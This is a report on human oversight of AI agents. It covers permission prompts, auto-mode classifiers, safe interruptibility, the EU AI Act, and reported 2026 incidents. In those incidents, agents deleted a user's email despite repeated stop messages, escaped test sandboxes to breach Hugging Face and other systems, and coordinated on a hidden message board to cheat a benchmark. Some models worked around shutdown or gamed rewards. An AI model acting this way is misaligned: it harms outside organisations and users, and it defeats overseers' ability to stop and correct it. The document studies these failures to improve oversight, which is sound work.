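Anthropic later had a research vendor test permission prompts on 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a special environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

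Of the 1,053 testers, 910 approved the command and 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Early in a session testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused only about 5 per cent. This decline resembles what Bainbridge wrote about monitoring, except that the testers had to keep responding to prompts. Regularly clicking a button evidently doesn't keep people attentive to what they are approving.

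The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers would probably be more careful with a database that their company depends on. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may also be more careful than usual. Some of the fall over the session may reflect differences between the testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few. Anthropic commissioned the study and published it to support a change in its product. Still, the true rate would have to be several times higher for prompts to look like a dependable safeguard.

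Independent researchers seem to have studied the agents more than the people who supervise them. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news report, describes *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study of about 7,500 runs of four programming agents. OpenHands, which asks permission before continuing, went beyond the user's request in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, depending on the test, while the other three agents did so in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. In a separate comparison, deleting one sentence that required the user's consent raised Claude Code's rate from 0 to 17.1 per cent.

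So requiring an agent to ask permission can restrain it, at least in tests. But these results don't show whether the person who is asked will answer well. An independent study of that would need to follow people working on their own projects for several weeks, with harmless decoys among the real prompts.

### One harmful action in a hundred

A hypothetical session shows why small error rates matter. An agent takes 100 actions, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. The user sees a prompt for every action and approves half of the harmful ones by mistake. Each action then has a 0.5 per cent chance of being harmful and getting through, and the chance that at least one does so is

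1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

About 37 per cent of such sessions contain no harmful action and some contain several, so the chance isn't 50 per cent. If the user instead approved 86.4 per cent of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance would be 58 per cent.

Now suppose the designers remove most of the prompts. Of the 100 actions, 95 change files, and the user can undo these changes because the software keeps earlier versions. The agent takes these actions without asking. The other five, such as sending an email to a customer, can't be undone, so the agent still asks about them. With only five prompts to answer, the user reads more carefully and mistakenly approves only one in ten harmful actions.

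| Chance of at least one harmful action | Prompt for all 100 actions | Prompt for the five irreversible ones |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Reversible | 38% | 62% |

The new design makes permanent harm five times less likely but reversible harm more common, because nobody checks those 95 actions beforehand. That tradeoff is good if the user looks at the result and can easily undo a mistake, but bad if the user doesn't notice the mistake until other work depends on it.

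The gain also depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the software treats one of the five irreversible actions as reversible, the agent takes it without asking, and the chance of permanent harm rises from 0.5 to about 1.4 per cent. Sorting is hard because it depends on context. For example, whether a deletion command does serious harm may depend on whether the folder has saved versions.

We also do not know that the user would become more careful. If the user still approved half of the harmful actions, the risk of permanent harm would stay at 2.5 per cent, though the user would answer 95 fewer questions. The calculation also treats each action as independent. In practice, an agent that has misunderstood a task may take ten harmful actions in a row, so the harm would be concentrated in fewer sessions, and those sessions would be worse.

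In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. If that figure is roughly right, an agent that asked permission only for those actions would interrupt its user less than once per hundred actions on average.

### Software that approves in the user's place

Anthropic chose a different way to cut the number of prompts, an "auto mode" in which software decides whether the agent may go ahead. On 14 August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team subscriptions, and it later announced the same change for most of its other apps.

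The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without approval, partly because programmers can review edits through version control, a record of every change. A second language model, the classifier, checks most other actions. Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The classifier first does a quick check for anything suspicious, then reasons more slowly about anything it flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to turn to the user.

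The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test. It stopped 800 that the human testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. If a classifier missed 11 per cent of harmful actions, the chance of at least one getting through in the hypothetical session of 100 actions would be about 10 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the testers.

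The commands in that test were clearly dangerous, but real mistakes are often less obvious. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Someone who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change to a program, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the program's shared history.

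Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and it conceded in March that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

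People can't realistically approve every step taken by a large fleet of agents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, and that the company analysed more than a billion of its agents' decisions that month. If a person spent five seconds approving each decision, the company would need nearly 9,000 full-time staff for this task. Instead, software checks each action beforehand, and people review about 50 high-priority cases a week. The agents behind this year's incidents at AI developers also worked without anyone approving each step.

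Every such arrangement lets something through. Anthropic notes that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss, so it also limits what an agent can access. The user's remaining protection is to notice that something is going wrong and stop the agent.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email and other accounts. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she then asked it to check her personal inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began clearing the inbox without waiting for her approval.

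Yue was away from the computer, following the agent on her phone. Her screenshots, which Willison (2026) describes, show that at 6.00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6.02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with a note about looping until everything old was gone. By the time she had run to her Mac mini and killed the processes, the agent had moved hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive.

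OpenClaw had a stop command that would probably have worked. It aborts its current task when it receives a message containing only the word "stop", but Yue never sent that word by itself, as PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* points out. The software apparently treated her longer messages as ordinary conversation. Like the crew of Lion Air flight 610, she had a control that could have ended the problem, but nothing in front of her pointed to it.

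Within days, OpenClaw's developers added new phrases that stop the agent. The release notes for OpenClaw (2026) list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among them, both of which Yue had typed, but don't mention her. The phrase still has to be the whole message, so a user who writes "please stop deleting my emails" may also fail to stop the agent. With a large stop button on the phone, users wouldn't have to guess the wording.

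Yue believes the agent ignored her original instruction to wait because the instruction was lost in compaction, a step in which the software replaces older text with a summary. Compaction happens when the context window, the limited amount of text a language model can work with at once, fills up. The window has to hold the user's instructions and every email the agent reads. Her test inbox was small enough to fit, but her real inbox wasn't. Her explanation is plausible but not certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, and may have missed one.

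When Yue asked afterwards whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Her question had just restated the instruction, so the reply is poor evidence of what the model had in its context earlier and does little to contradict her explanation. The agent also said that it had saved the instruction as a "hard rule" in a file that survives compaction, but a rule in that file is still only text, which the model might not follow. If Yue had let the agent read her mail but not move or delete it, losing the instruction would have done no damage.

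The story is based on Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer acknowledges that it might not be real. The release notes give it some indirect support. The harm was limited, since people can usually recover email from the trash for a while. But Yue noticed the problem within minutes, understood it and tried to intervene at once, and still couldn't stop the agent from where she was.

### Why a learner may come to avoid interruption

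OpenClaw carried on because Yue's messages didn't trigger its stop function. An agent that learns from experience could also come to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute analysed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours those that earn more.

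In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside to fetch more, which earns a larger reward. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to stop the robot and bring it in. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot gets from going outside, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

Whether the robot learns this depends on how it calculates the value of going outside. Suppose that sorting earns 0.6 points and fetching a box earns 1 point, while a robot that returns empty-handed earns nothing. Two standard learning rules, Sarsa and Q-learning, differ in one term (leaving out the usual discount for later rewards):

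- Sarsa: value of an action = reward now + value of the next action the robot **actually takes**
- Q-learning: value of an action = reward now + value of the **best** next action available

Going through the door earns no points by itself. Once outside, the robot fetches a box half the time, and the other half the person overrides it and makes it return. Under Sarsa, going outside is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 points, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay in. Under Q-learning, going outside is worth 1 point, because Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, fetching a box, even when the person prevents it. The robot therefore keeps going out despite the interruptions.

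Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts it. They proved that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and that a small change to Sarsa gives it the property too. One condition is that the agent keeps trying all its actions often enough, so people can't interrupt it every time from the start. A drawback is that a robot that people carry inside when it rains, for example, never learns to come in by itself, so somebody has to keep fetching it.

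The proofs don't carry over directly to agents such as Claude Code or OpenClaw, because developers train the underlying language model in advance and pressing stop during a session doesn't normally change what it has learned. The problem could still arise during training. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks and give it nothing for interrupted ones, training may favour behaviour that makes interruption less likely. In tests, current language models usually comply with instructions to stop, but some have continued or worked around a shutdown. A stop control that acts outside the model, such as OpenClaw's one-word command, doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

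## How long AI developers took to notice what their agents had done in 2026

Summer Yue noticed within minutes that her agent was clearing out her inbox, because she had only one agent to follow. AI developers run thousands of agents at once to train and test them, more than anyone can watch. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both found out late that their agents had gained access to other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI took nine days to notice in the best-documented case, and Anthropic about three months in its earliest.

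Detection lag is the time between a system's harmful act and its operator learning of it. It roughly measures situational understanding, since nobody can intervene in an act they don't know about. If agents cause harm for two days and their developer finds out after nine days, even stopping them immediately prevents none of that harm. A short lag doesn't prove that the operator understands the situation, though, because people can see an alert at once and still misjudge it.

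### Who noticed first

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who noticed first | What the developer then stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models gain access to outside systems in three incidents | From April | Late July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Cyber tests of unreleased models, and some training |
| OpenAI's agents contribute to an outage at Wikimedia | May | | Wikimedia | |
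| OpenAI's agents enter Australia's national health data portal | June | | | |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face | The test, then all work with the main model involved |
| OpenAI's agents exceed their instructions on US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | | |
| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | September | By 20 September | | Training and internal use of its most advanced models |

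Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, caught and contained the July attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Cybernews' *Wikimedia uncovers unauthorized activity by OpenAI’s AI agents across its platforms* reports that OpenAI's agents downloaded large amounts of data from Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the June incident, according to Sözcü's Turkish news report *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* mentions that Google has also faced reports of AI misbehaviour.

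The incidents differ greatly in severity. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports, for example, that agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The attack on Hugging Face is the worst incident that OpenAI has found so far.

More cases will probably emerge. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company is still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, which could take months.

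Any average lag calculated now will therefore be too short. Suppose ten incidents happened in May, and the developer finds five within a week and the other five after eight months. Someone calculating the average in October would count only the first five and get a week at most, when the true average is about four months.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company switched off certain safeguards for the test to measure what its models could do, and relied on isolation instead. Each agent was supposed to be isolated in its own sandbox, but in practice the agents had a route to the internet and contact with agents on other tasks.

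Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. The company's own account gives the dates.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and some forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
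| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline, closed known weaknesses and let cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's disclosure | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | It began an investigation |
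| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They told Hugging Face and blocked the test |

The length of the detection lag depends on whose knowledge counts. Somebody at OpenAI knew about the forbidden internet access within days of agents first gaining it on 26 May. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. The lag is 55 days if it runs from 26 May until the company connected its agents with the attack. For control, the lag should run until somebody who can stop the system knows what happened and understands why they should stop it. The mechanics who prepared Lion Air flight 610 had a similar problem, because the previous crew had reported only some of what they had seen.

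The responders on 27 June had better information than the leaders had a week later. They knew which test was responsible and that its agents were communicating, so in Endsley's terms they had perceived the problem and understood at least part of it. But they apparently failed to project where it would lead, and faster alerts alone would not have corrected that judgement.

The attack was over before OpenAI knew of it. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI eventually discovered the attack through an alert about the agents' separate attempts to gain more control of OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had left those systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

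Stopping everything also took time. OpenAI began halting ExploitGym runs soon after the alert. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving the main model's family, and on 25 July it stopped training that model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed. A developer running many copies of a model in different places needs to know where they all are before it can stop them all.

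The delay also mattered because the agents were still learning. OpenAI trained the main model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. It later reviewed one of the training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, which probably made them more likely to try it in the test. If an operator is slow to notice an agent's behaviour during training, the training may therefore strengthen that behaviour.

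Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board. He says they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring software to accept it. This independent evidence covers only 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI defined as the period of the incident. The account of the missed warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI itself. It seems credible because it embarrasses the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown that it is complete.

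### Anthropic's unread transcripts

An outside company was running cyber tests on Anthropic's models with safeguards removed. Its test environment had a working internet connection by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of it to get online. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of that environment. There was nothing else to stop the models when the configuration was wrong.

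Anthropic had also incorrectly told the models that they had no internet access, and it thinks this may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real. It calls their behaviour reckless as well, because they were willing to take harmful actions to solve a narrow task. Its investigators are still trying to establish how much the models recognised.

The evidence was in Anthropic's records from the start, but the company generally had software review only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. It began a fuller review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Sampling works well for frequent problems and badly for rare ones. If a company reviews 5 per cent of its transcripts at random and three of them contain a breach, the chance that it looks at even one of the three is

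1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent.

Even then, the reviewer has to recognise the breach. In its later alignment assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe either. It has since added a test with a faulty environment and a task the model can't solve within the rules.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 4 August. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions. They needed to see what the model was doing with its connection and be able to halt it, since checking that the sandbox was closed would not have helped.

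### What the developers changed

| Change | Developer | Design or use |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models train without internet access, using stored web pages | OpenAI | Design |
| Several independent barriers separate high-risk work from other systems | OpenAI | Design |
| Software monitors models' reasoning and actions during training and tests | OpenAI | Design |
| Staff must pause the activity if they can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes | OpenAI | Use |
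| New rules set out who may order a pause and when to escalate a problem | OpenAI | Use |
| Software blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person | Anthropic | Design |
| Prompts state limits as instructions, such as not to access the internet | Anthropic | Design, of the test |
| Testers check before starting that the sandbox is closed and the task is solvable | Anthropic | Use |

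The check that tasks are solvable looks justified. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task runs out of permitted methods and has only prohibited ones left to try.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it supplies with its commercial agents could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. But some attempts will still occur when a company runs a test thousands of times, so it needs a closed sandbox even with a good prompt.

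OpenAI's 30-minute rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a test stops unless somebody can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, so the whole process should take about an hour. During the attack, around eleven and a half hours passed between the agents' first access to Hugging Face's confidential data and the first command they ran on its servers. Stopping the test within an hour of that first access would have prevented the command.

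OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the company improved its monitors' ability to catch these types of behaviour after studying this incident, so they would naturally do well on it. The 30 minutes also start only when a monitor detects something, and the lag is as long as before if none does.

False alarms could weaken the rule. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a week, ten of them dangerous, and its monitors flag all ten plus one in every 10,000 harmless sessions. Staff would receive about 110 alerts a week, 100 of them false. Any alert they couldn't clear in time would interrupt somebody's work, so they would be under pressure to clear alerts quickly. Anthropic has already seen something like this. Its human reviewers dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms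 and left the environments in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Anthropic's blocking software avoids this problem because it acts before any person has to decide. It resembles the automatic shutdown that Bainbridge recommended for failures that happen too fast for an operator to respond. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if the staff it alerts don't respond.

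### Pausing training

A developer that knows something is wrong but not how far it extends can stop everything that might be affected, which is the bluntest form of control during use. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI halted work in its research clusters in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training and tests continued (Fortune (2026)).

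OpenAI announced another pause on 25 September, hours after it disclosed the incidents on government websites. Condon's report connects the two, but OpenAI later said it had paused because of the research model that had gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause would therefore have begun on 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced it.

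Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped training in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed both kinds of test and most of the training, but some environments remained closed pending review.

Pauses are expensive, and OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research, though it gives no sum. Some of the expense continues after the pause ends, because the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Pauses can also delay safety work. Anthropic's outside testers could not look for dangerous abilities in its unreleased models while their tests were suspended. OpenAI gave its safety research priority but still had to move it to the new environments before it could continue.

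A developer that notices a problem early can sometimes avoid a long pause. In February Anthropic saw that a model in training had begun to game its rewards, so it went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed training. Restoring an earlier version would not have undone a breach of somebody else's system. Sözcü reports that OpenAI's agents also posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside hosting sites. OpenAI had most of them taken down, but it couldn't warn the users because it had already removed the information linking the images to their accounts.

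The summer pause did not prevent the September incident, which suggests that OpenAI restarted before its isolation was reliable. But the September model got only limited access, and OpenAI says it contained the incident. If OpenAI noticed within hours or a few days, that would be an improvement on July. Still, a single case can't show that the new monitoring works in general.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found routes to the live internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks, and OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before training resumed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the offline training that replaced the old arrangement. The new setup relies less on human monitoring, because a model that gets out of its sandbox should still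 be inside another closed network.

Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw in a pilot review earlier in the year that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to restore broader internet access for models in training, and Engadget notes that the company hasn't said what improvements that would take.

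## The EU AI Act: duties split between provider and deployer

OpenAI both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could change their design and its own working rules together. More often, one organisation develops an AI system and another uses it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides the duties of human oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

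These duties cover "high-risk" systems and do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that the EU already regulates. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services among the fields where a stand-alone system can count as high-risk.

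### What an overseer has to be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the rule on human oversight as amended up to July 2026. Oversight can come from measures the provider builds into the system, measures it identifies for the deployer to carry out, or both. This is the distinction between control by design and control in use, although the Act doesn't use those terms. The provider chooses the measures in either case, even though the deployer usually knows more about its own staff and workload.

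The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Understanding or intervention |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour | Mainly understanding |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Understanding, of the overseer's own tendencies |
| Interpret the output correctly | Understanding |
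| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Intervention |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state | Intervention |

The list closely matches iPRAW's two requirements and adds automation bias, which iPRAW leaves out. But it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, and training in AI didn't fully protect the doctors in Qazi's trial from it.

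The list does not include time, and neither did iPRAW's grid. Article 14 does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a court could decide that ten seconds is too short for that. But the article does not specify how much time would be enough, and it requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

A provider would struggle to defend reading "either one or both" as permission to leave all the oversight to the deployer, because the same article requires a suitable interface and a way to halt the system, which only the provider can build. The Act's introductory notes guide its interpretation, and the one on oversight, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, goes further by calling, where appropriate, for built-in limits that the system itself cannot override.

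### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

The second person catches fewer of the first person's mistakes if both tend to make the same ones. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent, so the second check removes four-fifths of the mistakes. But suppose 10 per cent of false matches involve two people who look so alike that any checker would confirm them. If each checker still confirms 20 per cent overall and their other mistakes are independent, both will confirm about 11 per cent, so the second check removes a little under half of the mistakes. It will remove fewer still if the second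 checker knows what the first decided, which is presumably why the Act requires separate verification.

The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are probably the main users of this technology, and a false match can get somebody arrested, so national laws could remove the second check where people need it most.

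### Design first, then guards, then training

Safety engineers generally deal with a hazard in a fixed order. They first try to remove it by design. If they can't, they put a guard between the hazard and the people near it, and they rely on warnings and training only for the remaining risk. A factory that glues a part instead of sawing it has no blade that can cut anyone. If it must saw, it can enclose the blade, which protects even a tired worker until somebody takes the cover off. A warning sign works only if the worker reads it and remembers it at the right moment.

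The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, follows the same order. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It must then, where appropriate, add measures to control the risks it can't eliminate. Finally, it must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

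Human oversight mostly belongs to the later steps. This reading fits Article 14, which describes oversight as particularly important for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider that knows its software ranks women too low should therefore correct the software before asking a recruiter to watch for the problem.

Article 9 also requires the provider to consider what knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the setting in which people will probably use the system. As with the controllability ratings in ISO 26262, overestimating people's abilities makes the remaining risk look smaller without changing the product.

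### What makes a system controllable

The Act doesn't explain in engineering terms what a controllable system is. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification known as TS 8200, tries to. It comes from the two main international standards bodies and sets two conditions:

- The system can represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
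- The system can accept the controller's instructions and carry them out, so that its state changes.

These are technical versions of understanding and intervention. The specification builds on them with advice about states, which are distinct stages of a system's operation, such as ranking, waiting for approval or halted. Each state should last long enough for people to test it and act on it. Qualified people should be able to observe it, for example through logs, and defined operations should lead into it. A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Under the specification, a state counts as unsafe if its safety is uncertain.

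TS 8200 also covers the transfer of control between the machine and a person. One example is a takeover request to the driver of a Level 3 car. The designer has to plan how a controller takes over and releases the points where control is possible, how much time and other resources this takes, and what happens if either side is uncertain during the transfer. The specification also describes how to test whether control works.

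But the two conditions concern the machine, so a system can meet both and still have a display that its overseer misreads or a command that the overseer doesn't know. The controller can be a person or another system, and TS 8200 calls controllability a "technical prerequisite" of human oversight. TS 8200 defines an out-of-control state as an unsafe one in which the system can't receive or carry out feasible instructions. By this definition, OpenClaw was apparently not out of control when it cleared Summer Yue's inbox, because it could still have carried out the right command.

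A company can prove that it complies with the AI Act by following European standards, once the EU has formally recognised them, but following TS 8200 is not proof. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, describes EN 18228, a newly developed standard that turns Article 9 on risk management into a step-by-step process. The European standards bodies are also responsible for a standard on human oversight, but it does not appear to be finished. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guideline on putting Article 14 into practice.

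### A hiring system under both sets of duties

Suppose a software company sells a system that ranks job applicants and proposes which ones to reject, and a supermarket chain buys it. The provider's duties come mainly from Articles 9, 13 and 14. Article 13 covers the instructions for use. The deployer's come from the European Commission's *Article 26*, and the two companies might carry them out like this:

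| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Leaves gender and nationality out of the model and tests the rankings for bias | Chooses two recruiters with the necessary competence, training and authority, and supports them |
| Information | States how accurate the rankings are and when they become less reliable | Tells applicants that it uses the system |
| Daily use | Shows the reasons for each ranking and holds each rejection until a recruiter confirms it | Has a recruiter read each application before confirming a rejection |
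| Trouble | Includes a control that halts the ranking and leaves all applications in place | Suspends the system if it has reason to think it presents a risk, and informs the provider and the authorities |
| Records | Makes the software log rankings and decisions | Keeps the logs for at least six months |

Suppose the system proposes 1,200 rejections a week, and the provider expects a recruiter to spend four minutes on each. That is 80 hours of reading. The supermarket gives its two recruiters ten hours each, so they have one minute per application. Both recruiters are experienced and well trained, and either may overrule the software.

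If 5 per cent of the proposed rejections are mistakes, 60 suitable applicants are at risk every week. If recruiters notice half of the mistakes when they have four minutes and a tenth when they have one, they would catch 30 a week in the time the provider intended, but they catch only six in the time they actually have. The log still records that a qualified person approved every rejection.

Whether the supermarket has broken the law depends largely on the provider's instructions for use, which Article 26 requires a deployer to follow. If the instructions specify four minutes per application, the supermarket is violating them. If they say only that a trained recruiter must review every rejection, it can argue that it complied. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures and list the computing and hardware resources the system needs, but it doesn't mention staff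 time. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out those measures.

A regulator could reply that recruiters who get a quarter of the time they need lack the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. That seems the better reading, but someone has to discover the shortage first. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that when companies have to document this duty, they typically point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart would not reveal the shortage, because it doesn't show how long recruiters spend on an application.

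The provider could close the gap by stating in its instructions how many minutes each case needs, or by making the software propose only as many rejections as the recruiters have time to read. It has little commercial reason to do either, since the supermarket bought the system to save recruiters' time and might not have bought one that required 80 hours of reading a week.

The two companies could also use the 20 hours differently. Recruiters could spend four minutes on each of the 300 rejected applicants who came closest to passing, and leave the other 900 rejections unreviewed. If those 300 included 40 of the 60 mistakes, the recruiters would correct 20 mistakes instead of six. This resembles the sorting in the MASAI mammography trial, and it works only if the software's mistakes are concentrated near the cut-off. Software biased against a group may put that group's best applicants at the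 bottom of the list, where recruiters wouldn't review them.

Recruiters would also struggle to learn from their mistakes, because a supermarket finds out how the people it hires perform but rarely how those it rejected would have done.

### Professionals who saw the bias and could overrule it

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

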